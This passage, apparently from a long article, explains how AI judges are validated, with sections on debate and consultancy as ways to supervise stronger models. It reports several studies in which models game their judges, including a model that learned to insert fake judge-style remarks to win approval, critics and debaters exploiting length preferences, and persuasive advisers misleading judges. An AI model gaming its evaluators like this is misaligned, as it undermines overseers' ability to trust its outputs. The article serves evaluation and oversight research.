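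The new labels have to come from people, and even Auto-Judge doesn't fully meet this requirement. On one of its three 2025 tracks, the official scores came from Auto-ARGUE running on Llama 3.3. A Llama 3.1 judge matched those scores better than a Qwen2.5 judge did, whereas Qwen2.5 did better on the other two tracks. The differences were small, but Farzi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the shared model family. A team using that track to choose a judge could select the one most like the existing judge.

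The main obstacle to repeating the human work is cost, since a large TREC campaign can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) reduces the labelling by using an LLM's predictions to choose which documents people should judge, then using their labels to correct the predictions for the rest. This method beat existing ones at almost every budget tested. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* instead recommends that experts first decide what a good answer must contain and an LLM then check whether each answer contains it. Having people go first makes them less likely to approve a model's suggestions without thinking.

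## Debate judges: when persuading the judge is also the measure of success

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers before a judge. Researchers hope this will let people or weaker models supervise models that know more than they do.

Debate studies measure success in two ways. Approval is the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater, which researchers can calculate from the verdicts alone. Accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, so calculating it also requires an answer key.

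Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, where the judge's approval is the only measure available. Researchers can use that approval to train or rank debaters without circularity, because a debater's job is to win. The reasoning becomes circular when they treat a debater's wins as proof that it is truthful, or that debate works, without having checked the judge against anything outside the debates. A judge that always sided with the longer argument would also produce a clear winner, even if the winner's answer were false.

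### One model in several roles

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied how approval relates to accuracy using models from 2023. They used questions about science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified.

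The team made debaters more persuasive with best-of-n sampling. A debater generated up to 32 versions of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which also had no access to the story, estimated how likely it was to choose each version over a stock reply, and the version with the highest estimate went into the debate. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading a critique.

Four base models with various settings gave 20 debaters, which met in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share

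1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 when the team pooled the verdicts of three LLM judges, and Claude 2.1 without optimization defined zero. The formula gives GPT-4-Turbo 69% of the debates between them.

GPT-4-Turbo debaters took the first three places in the tournament, and GPT-4-Turbo was also the strongest judge the team compared. The same model had picked the arguments and judged the tournament, so this looks very much like the loop described at the start.

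### What kept the result from being circular

The main safeguard was the answer key, which showed that GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest judge because it picked the correct answer most often. Approval alone could not have shown this. The team also measured persuasiveness on 291 questions and accuracy on 400 others. On the second set, each debater argued against a copy of itself, so any preference the judge had for a model's style helped both sides equally. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

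The ratings help explain this. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong one. Nearly all models were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. By the Elo formula, if a judge is 76% accurate when a model debates itself, the correct side has an advantage of about 200 points.

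In a second check, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences had played no part in choosing the arguments, judged the same matches. Their accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings. The published rankings of the 20 debaters give rank correlations of 0.97 between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, 0.94 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 0.98 between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Correlations this high are easier to reach when the debaters differ as widely as these did.

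GPT-4-Turbo's role in picking arguments shows slightly in the rankings. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo ranked Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 fourth, while Claude 2.1 ranked that debater seventh and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked it eighth. This is the opposite of self-preference, but it is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo having picked the Claude arguments it rated highly.

The comparison between judges is less secure for the same reason. GPT-4-Turbo read arguments that it had helped to select, an advantage the other judges lacked. When a different model, GPT-4-Base, picked the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The team used the same model to select and judge arguments because this gave the highest accuracy, so the answer key also influenced the design. GPT-4-Turbo was probably still the best of the three judges, but its measured lead may be too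 large.

### Choosing human judges without an answer key

As a third check, Khan and colleagues hired 30 people as judges and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the correct answers afterwards. Selecting the judges who were most accurate on the hard questions would have required the labels that debate is supposed to do without, so the team used two other criteria. It dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21 judges.

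Agreement can stand in for accuracy if the consensus is usually right. If each judge's errors are independent of the consensus, the agreement formula used earlier for answer keys applies. When the consensus is right on 90% of the questions, an 85% accurate judge agrees with it 78% of the time and a 65% accurate judge 62%, so the screen keeps the better judge. When the consensus is right on only 40%, they agree with it 43% and 47% of the time, and the screen keeps the worse one. After making its choice, the team checked accuracy and found that it ranked the judges in much the same order as agreement did. That is good evidence that agreement tracked accuracy on these questions, but the check required an answer key.

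Screening people by agreement could easily work less well on other questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments. Before reading a debate, participants picked the correct statement only 41% of the time, so screening them by agreement at that point could favour those who share a popular misconception.

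The 21 judges then made 953 judgments on 47 new questions. The table gives the main results.

| | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An LLM judge that could read the story scored about 93%, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. The results with human judges also show that a persuasiveness rating depends partly on the judge that produced it. LLM judges rated two weaker debaters far apart, at 79 and −60, but human judges reached very similar accuracy with both.

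### Why the team did not optimize accuracy

Khan and colleagues had an answer key, but they tuned their debaters' prompts for Elo rating, which reflects how often a debater persuades the judge, and used accuracy to check the outcome. Rating was in one respect the better guide. The models had been trained to be honest, so a debater defending a wrong answer would sometimes admit it, which made the judge's choice easy and raised its accuracy. A prompt that made the wrong side concede every time would bring accuracy to 100% without showing anything about debate. Tuning for rating discourages such prompts because conceding lowers a debater's rating.

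A debater could also have raised its rating from the judge without improving its arguments. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave higher ratings to debaters that wrote 200 or 300 words than to those that wrote 100, so the team imposed strict word limits. With an early prompt, it also gave invented quotations as much weight as verified ones.

### With a single adviser, persuasion lowered accuracy

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Researchers assign the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. When Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, whereas more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. A team with only approval scores would have seen improvement in both cases.

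Part of this contrast is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the judge accepts an adviser defending the correct answer and q the chance that it accepts one defending the wrong answer. Then

approval = (p + q)/2 and accuracy = (p + 1 − q)/2.

If approval reaches 100%, both p and q are 1 and accuracy is 50%. Whenever approval is above 50%, accuracy can't exceed 150% minus approval. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, estimates that the AI judge in the experiment believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Its accuracy therefore could not have been above about 60%, which is consistent with the measured 54%.

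Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater can gain approval only if the other loses it. The decline under consultancy is thus partly due to a gullible judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a better-calibrated judge to address this, and trained the debaters by having them argue against themselves. According to the talk, debate was still the only method in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate.

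People resisted bad advisers better than the LLM judge did, but they still chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In three-quarters of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get the adviser to reveal the passage that would have exposed its bad advice. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage.

### When the judge can see everything

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study couldn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. A judge given the whole question can ignore the debate and work out the answer itself. When the team tried GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten ordinary benchmarks, debate did worse on nine of them than the best method without debate.

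Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, examined this more broadly, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. It clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when a text was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not help Gemma. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate than alone. A judge can apparently be too weak to follow a debate or too strong to need one, and the range in between was narrow.

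Approval was also a poorer guide to accuracy than in the earlier study. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Stronger debaters led to somewhat better judgments on tasks with a hidden text but made little difference on the others. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues noticed that both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities suggested, and they suspect that the judges favor their own model family.

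The most worrying result concerns advisers that choose their own answer, as a deployed model would. On text tasks without a hidden text, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 84% accurate and never catch a mistake. The judges came close to this, since they were about as convinced by the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

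### A rule for when debate helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for a condition that would explain such mixed results. In its version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem, the solution and both arguments, then marks the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks are competitive programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and programs or known solutions supply the true labels.

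The team paired each judge with a debater that solved more of the problems by itself. It compared debate with consultancy using macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy would overstate how well a lenient judge performs. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate | Judge checks claims in debate |
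|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 59% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | 29% | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | 13% | 14.0 | 91% |

The small changes for gpt-oss and the weaker Qwen pair are within the noise. The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved. Rounds after the critic's first message added almost nothing.

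Debate helped the best solver and the two worst but not the two in between, so the judges' own solve rates do not explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues propose instead that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than merely summarize them. On the first requirement, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge, and the weaker Qwen pair's critic was only 0.7 points better. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the critic's claims.

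The rule is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the same five cases that suggested it. A measure unrelated to debate would, by chance, rank the three successes above the two failures one time in ten. The team considered at least three measures, and if three were independent and meaningless, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is 27%. Both parts of the rule also hold in the same three cases and fail in the same two, so we can't tell whether each part is necessary. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis and say they can't fully separate it from general differences in ability.

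The first part may also be true almost by construction. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. If a judge ends up about as good as the critic, its gain must roughly equal the initial gap between them. The critic's verdict alone would then do as well. People would still need the judge because the critic is the stronger model, the one they want to supervise, and it might learn to mislead in training. These experiments didn't train the critic to mislead, so they can't show how much protection the judge would give.

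Applying the rule requires true labels, because only they can show whether the critic or the judge is the better classifier. Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the accuracy gap on the kind of task where a team plans to use debate. If the critic and the judge disagree on a quarter of solutions, about 400 labelled solutions are enough to reliably detect a seven-point gap. But for a research plan or ethical advice, someone must first decide what the correct labels are.

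### What happens when models train on approval

The experiments so far used models that had already been trained. Training puts much more pressure on a judge, because the model can learn whatever wins the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker, fixed Gemini judge as the reward. They kept the answer key out of training and used it only for monitoring.

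Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy and the judge's ability to spot errors fell. The model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's remarks, and about a third of the way through training, roughly 90% of its answers contained them. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the answer key.

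Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that a team without labels can't tell when the judge has begun to fail or which saved version of the model to keep. A method that stays near its peak therefore has an advantage beyond the two extra points. The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers think players trained through debate will likely exploit the judge unless developers limit them.

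Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that a judge's approval can mislead even without training. On ten programming problems, selecting the solution that a weak judge rated highest out of up to 20 raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. On visual puzzles, the same selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points. Approval rose on both tasks, so the researchers needed the known answers to tell whether accuracy had improved. The samples are small, but the contrast is clear.

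### Certifying a judge where no answer key exists

Researchers can do more to disqualify a debate judge without an answer key than to certify one. Several tests of this kind need only the judge's own verdicts:

- **Argue both sides.** Have an adviser defend each answer to the same question. A judge that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever answer is correct.
- **Swap the order.** If reversing the order of the debaters changes the winner in 20% of debates, the judge's average accuracy over the two orders is at most 90%.
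- **Tamper with the evidence.** Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified to see whether the judge would trust that side less. With the early prompt, it did not.

A judge can pass all three and still be wrong, for example by consistently believing a popular myth. Wide gaps between debaters' ratings don't prove that a judge is accurate either. Khan and colleagues found that better judges spread the ratings further apart, but a judge that consistently favored longer arguments would also do this.

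More judges help only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. In Carro and colleagues' newer study, a weighted vote after debate raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46% to 65%, while no way of combining LLM judges significantly improved theirs. When similar LLM judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a wrong minority did, even though the correct ones had been more confident. Agreement reached through discussion is therefore weak evidence that a panel of LLMs is right.

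Debate may not help an LLM judge even if it helps people. In the same study, debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58% and GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Positive evidence has to come from questions with known answers. Researchers can hide a text from the judge, as Khan and colleagues did, or use problems that a program can check. They then assume that the judge will do as well on questions whose answers are unknown. That assumption is weakest for the questions that matter most to alignment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in questions about values than in questions about mathematics.

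## Ways to break the circle and what each one removes

Researchers can fix most of the problems caused by choosing a reference judge with the metric it will later certify, but no single fix covers all of them. Some fixes take only a little planning, such as holding out a few items, while others need people to label answers. The right fix depends on which problem the team is worried about.

### Choosing on one set of items and certifying on another

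The inflated score is the easiest fault to remove. A team can pick its judge on one set of labelled items, then measure that judge's accuracy on a separate set. The second score is right on average.

When labels are scarce, setting some aside for certification leaves fewer for choosing the judge. In the earlier example of 16 candidate judges, a team that uses all 200 labels to choose gets a winner with an average true accuracy of 82.0% and a score that overstates it by 4.1 points. A team that chooses on 100 items and certifies on the other 100 gets a winner that is 0.4 points less accurate, at 81.6%, and an unbiased score with a standard error of 3.9 points. The split therefore replaces a predictable overstatement with noise of about the same size. Cutting the standard error to one point would take about 1,500 certification labels.

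The same rule applies when a team chooses how to combine several judges. Hossain and colleagues' methods for choosing among voting rules need about 100 trusted labels, and the team shouldn't reuse those labels to certify the result.

A benchmark can also keep some of its problems permanently private. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) released 615 of its 820 reasoning problems and kept 205 private. If a later model does much better on the public problems than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97 across the 47 entries tested so far. None of those models could have trained on any of the problems, so the correlation mainly shows that the two parts are comparable.

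None of this removes a bias built into the metric, which new items from the same source share.

### Taking the reference out of its own ranking

A team can leave the reference out of any ranking or correlation that uses its verdicts, as in the mathematics study, so that it can't win by construction. But close relatives, such as system Y in the earlier example, still rank near the top. Removing models from the same developer helps only somewhat, because models from different developers share mistakes too. Exclusion also leaves the reference without a score, so the team needs another judge to measure how good its reference is.

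The tested models can also influence the scale that later measures them. *GIM* estimates each problem's difficulty from the models' answers. Patel and colleagues checked this influence by removing each of the 47 entries in turn, re-estimating the difficulties and rescoring the missing entry. No score moved by more than 0.063 on a scale where the entries span more than 3 units. But many entries are the same model with a different amount of thinking time, so removing one usually leaves other entries for that model in place. Removing a whole model family would be a stricter test.

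### Repeating the analysis with each leading candidate

If a conclusion holds whichever leading candidate serves as the reference, it doesn't depend on the choice among them. *GIM* includes a test of this. Five judges scored every response, and Patel and colleagues also ranked the 48 entries separately by each judge's scores. No entry moved by more than five places, and the top eight moved by at most three.

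A group of 15 people working with AI tools came first under two of the five judges. GPT 5.4 Pro came first under two others at its highest thinking setting, and under the fifth at the next setting down. The broad order is robust, but whether people with AI tools beat the best model depends on the judge. Patel and colleagues treat the human result as a pilot.

Three of the five judges were also among the models being ranked, and they showed little bias towards their own answers. GPT-5.4 Mini put its own high-setting answers in 32nd place, while the other four judges put them between 27th and 31st. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemma 4 31B ranked themselves at most one place above the highest rank any other judge gave them. One likely reason is that the judges saw an expert's reference answer and, for 64% of the problems, a list of specific criteria, which left little room for stylistic preference.

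Rotation reveals less when each candidate's answers serve as an answer key. With two candidates, each scores 100% against its own key, and both get the same score against the other's because agreement is symmetrical, so the scores can't show which candidate is better.

Three candidates seem to offer a way out. For yes/no questions with independent errors, let A₁₂ be the agreement between candidates 1 and 2, and a₁ and a₂ their accuracies. Then

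2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three candidates give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies without any true labels:

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1)/(2A₂₃ − 1).

The method fails when candidates share errors. Suppose that in the earlier example, with the judge 80% accurate, system X 90% and system Y 75%, X errs independently of the other two. The judge agrees with X on 74% of questions and with Y on 95%, and X agrees with Y on 70%. The formula then gives accuracies of 73% for X, 93% for Y and 102% for the judge. The 102% is impossible, which shows that an assumption is wrong. If the judge and Y agreed on only 80% of questions, the formula would give 78% for X, 85% for Y and 92% for the judge. These figures look reasonable but are wrong, and they still rank X last even though it is the most accurate of the three.

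### Panels and corrections for each judge

A panel dilutes any one judge's favour to its relatives and averages out mistakes that only one judge makes. How much it helps depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their combined verdict is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Half of those shared errors were wrong answers of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of the items.

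A panel of judges with correlation r is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, no matter how many it includes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models, which gives a limit of 1.8.

Researchers can also correct each judge for its leniency, which makes verdicts from different judges comparable. *GIM* converts each score to log-odds, y, and fits

y = a(θ − b) + γ + error.

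Here θ is the tested model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. The judge's leniency is γ, and its five values add up to zero, ranging from −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to +0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash. Scoring every model with a single judge shifted abilities by an average of up to 0.36 without the correction and at most 0.06 with it. With the correction, no entry moved more than three places from its position under the full panel.

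This lets other researchers place a new model on the scale with only one of the five judges. A sixth judge would first have to score the problems so that researchers could estimate its leniency. The correction assumes that a judge is equally lenient to every model and, unlike the regression in *Play Favorites*, has no term for a judge's preference for its own model family. Patel and colleagues compare the single-judge results with the panel's own scores, so a close match doesn't show that the panel is right. They list the lack of human verdicts as a limitation.

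A correction has to separate bias from quality. Swapping the order of two answers does this for position bias, because it leaves their quality unchanged. No such swap exists for a judge that overrates a particular model, since the verdicts would look the same if that model were actually better.

When researchers can model a judge's bias, correcting it can matter more than choosing comparisons efficiently. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to identify the best items in a set with 120 comparisons by a Llama judge. The basic method found 50% of them. Choosing comparisons more efficiently raised this only to 51%, because it made a biased ranking more precise. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

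### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Removing inherited errors requires information from outside the judge, and this often exists for part of the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 code directories. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Using only the 15 expert scores would avoid this, but at 80% agreement the standard error would be about 10 percentage points.

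Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few true labels with many machine verdicts without treating the verdicts as true. The corrected score is

(judge's average score on the unlabelled items) + (average of true score minus judge's score on the labelled items).

The second part estimates how far off the judge's scores are and corrects for it. If the labelled items are a random sample, the corrected result is right on average, however bad the judge is.

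Suppose a team has 500 labelled yes/no questions and uses the 80% accurate judge's answers as the key for 10,000 unlabelled ones. On the labelled questions, system X's true score is on average 16 points higher than its score under the judge's key, so adding 16 points corrects its 74% to the true 90%. The same method lowers Y's score from 95% to 75%.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% |
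| Judge's score | 74% | 95% |
| Average correction | +16 points | −20 points |
| Average corrected score | 90% | 75% |
| Standard error, 500 labels alone | 1.34 points | 1.94 points |
| Standard error, corrected score | 1.92 points | 1.80 points |
| Standard error, best weighting | 1.23 points | 1.79 points |

The correction removes both the inherited errors and the favour to Y. For X, though, it gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and averaging the 500 labels. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows why. For X, it is

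0.74 × 0.26/10,000 + (0.20 − 0.16²)/500 = 0.000368,

and the square root is 1.92 points. Almost all of this comes from the second term, the uncertainty about the judge's mistakes. The judge is wrong on 20% of questions and X on only 10%, so estimating the judge's effect on the score takes more labels than estimating X's accuracy directly.

The remedy is to average the corrected score with the labels-only score, using the weights that give the smallest variance. For X, the corrected score gets a weight of 27%, and the standard error falls to 1.23 points. The 10,000 verdicts then provide a useful gain, equivalent to adding about 95 labels. A reader who saw only the uncorrected score of 74%, with its standard error of 0.44 points, could easily think the verdicts helped much more.

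The method also works for more complicated scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search, where people label single documents but the metric scores a whole query. The paper tests the adapted method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation, across items, between a system's true scores and the scores the judge gives it. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels can give a more precise estimate than 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels would give alone. If the judge's scores are wrong at least as often as the system is, ρ² is at most one half, so a team still needs at least half as many labels as it would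 without the judge.

For example, suppose a system fails on 10% of items and its judge also scores 10% of items wrongly. In the best case, the judge rejects every failure and an equal number of good answers. Only half of the rejected answers are then real failures, so people still have to check many of them. Combined with the judge's scores, the human labels are as informative as 1.8 times as many labels alone.

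A judge's high agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee any saving. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge approves a random 95% of the system's answers, the judge's verdicts match the truth on about 90% of items. The judge's approval rate also matches the system's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain was less than twofold except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped consistently, but the gain was still less than twofold for the strongest systems. In earlier studies reviewed by Dorner and colleagues, this kind of correction rarely raised the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

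The models in these experiments are now old, but the theorem depends on how often the judge is wrong compared with the system, not on which models a team uses. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from twofold to eightfold. Judges can therefore save far more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the tested system is weak. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can give more precise results than human labels alone if it is accurate enough. The saving is smallest for a new model that may be better than every available judge.

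### Why one correction may not fit every system

A team comparing many systems would like to measure the judge's errors once and reuse the result. Let p be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A standard correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, then gives

true accuracy = (share accepted + q − 1)/(p + q − 1).

For system X, p and q are both 0.8, and the formula turns 74% back into 90%. With the same p and q, it turns system Y's 95% into 125%. The judge accepts all of Y's correct answers and rejects only a fifth of its wrong ones, so the values measured on X don't apply to Y.

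*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a less extreme case in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying a shared correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, so the corrected result was further from the truth but still looked conclusive. Correcting each model with its own labels put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a gap.

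The denominator p + q − 1 was a warning sign, at 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A value of 0 means that the judge can't tell right from wrong, and dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies any error in p and q. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each tested model, and weakening the conclusion if it is low or differs much between models. Even good values don't guarantee a correct result. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the values looked acceptable, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner.

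The amount of human labelling needed to correct each system separately depends on the task. When a question has one right answer, a team can label it once and use that label to score every system. Each open-ended answer needs its own label, so labelling 500 answers from each of 16 systems requires 8,000 human labels.

For teams that only need to know whether a system passes a fixed standard, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the score. Suppose a team will tolerate failures on 5% of items, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 10% of good answers. For a system exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 13.5% of items, so a passing system's flag rate should be clearly below that. A small labelled set supplies the judge's error rates, and the test has to allow for their uncertainty.

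Teams can also choose more carefully which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge agrees with people. It draws 20 random sets of items, measures the judge's agreement with other LLMs on each, and gives human raters the set where that agreement is closest to its value on the full data. Compared with labelling one random set, this cut the average error by 18.7% and needed about a third fewer labels. It beat random selection 84% of the time when estimating agreement, but 65% of the time when the question was only whether the judge passed a fixed threshold.

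Other models influence this choice, but people still supply the labels. The set may look typical of the models' disagreements but contain too few of the mistakes they all share. Unell and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less noise, so the method suits a quick check of a judge better than a final certification.

### Screening judges before experts see them

If expert time is very short, a team can first reject unsuitable judges without using any labels. DeShong and colleagues, whose dental coach has not yet had an expert review, describe six stages. In the first five, the team defines what to measure, audits the judges' output, compares local judges with commercial ones, tests whether judges favour related models, and checks whether the final choice depends on the judge. In the sixth, experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores.

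The audit found faults that were visible without an answer key. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response in four of the six test conditions full marks for following instructions. It also gave slightly higher completeness marks to 35 responses that hit the length limit, most of which ended in repeated or unrelated text. Granite-4.2-30B barely lowered its relevance scores for these responses.

To test whether judges favour models from their own family, DeShong and colleagues compared two fine-tuned student models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Granite family. They measured how much higher each judge scored one student than the other, then compared that gap with the gap in scores from Gemma-4-31B, a judge that belongs to neither family. No judge showed a clear preference for its own family, but with 200 responses per student, the test could have missed a moderate preference.

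The comparison with commercial judges is the weakest stage, because it can reject a judge for being better than they are. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses for invented facts that none of the other four judges flagged. It may have been too suspicious, or it may have noticed inventions that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues plan to include these responses in the expert review, because even a few human verdicts on them should be especially informative. The rule also keeps a local judge whenever there is no clear difference, so a smaller test would let more judges through.

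### Does every standard need an earlier standard?

A sceptic could say that none of this breaks the circle, because someone had to decide that the experts were competent and the answer key was right, using another standard that someone also had to choose.

Scientists faced the same difficulty with temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they validated thermometers before they had one they could trust. A mercury thermometer gives correct readings between its fixed points only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing that directly would require knowing the true temperature, and so would require a thermometer already known to be accurate.

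In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided the problem by testing thermometers only for consistency. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, different instruments of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, without assuming that air expands evenly.

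Chang also describes how a standard can correct the one that came before it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, but later trusted them over their own senses. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both cases. Human labels can similarly be a reasonable starting point for LLM judges, and models have already helped people find mistakes in benchmark answer keys.

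Regnault's test could rule out a bad type of thermometer, but it couldn't prove that the remaining type was accurate, since all air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way. Shared error is a bigger worry for LLM judges because they learn from similar data. Regnault also varied the parts most likely to cause errors, such as the glass. Changing the order of the answers, the prompt and the model family is closer to what he did than rerunning one judge with the same prompt, which varies almost nothing. The theory of heat later gave physicists further support for their temperature measurements, but nobody has a comparable theory of tact or helpfulness.

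In "Epistemic Circularity" (1986), the philosopher William Alston considered arguments like defending eyesight by listing many occasions on which it was correct. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but the person making the argument had to use their senses to check each case. Alston argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the senses are reliable, but it can't help anyone who needs to find out whether they are. In later work, he pointed out that any method, even crystal-ball gazing, gets a perfect record if each of its results is checked only against itself. A reference judge that scores 100% against its own verdicts has the same kind of record.

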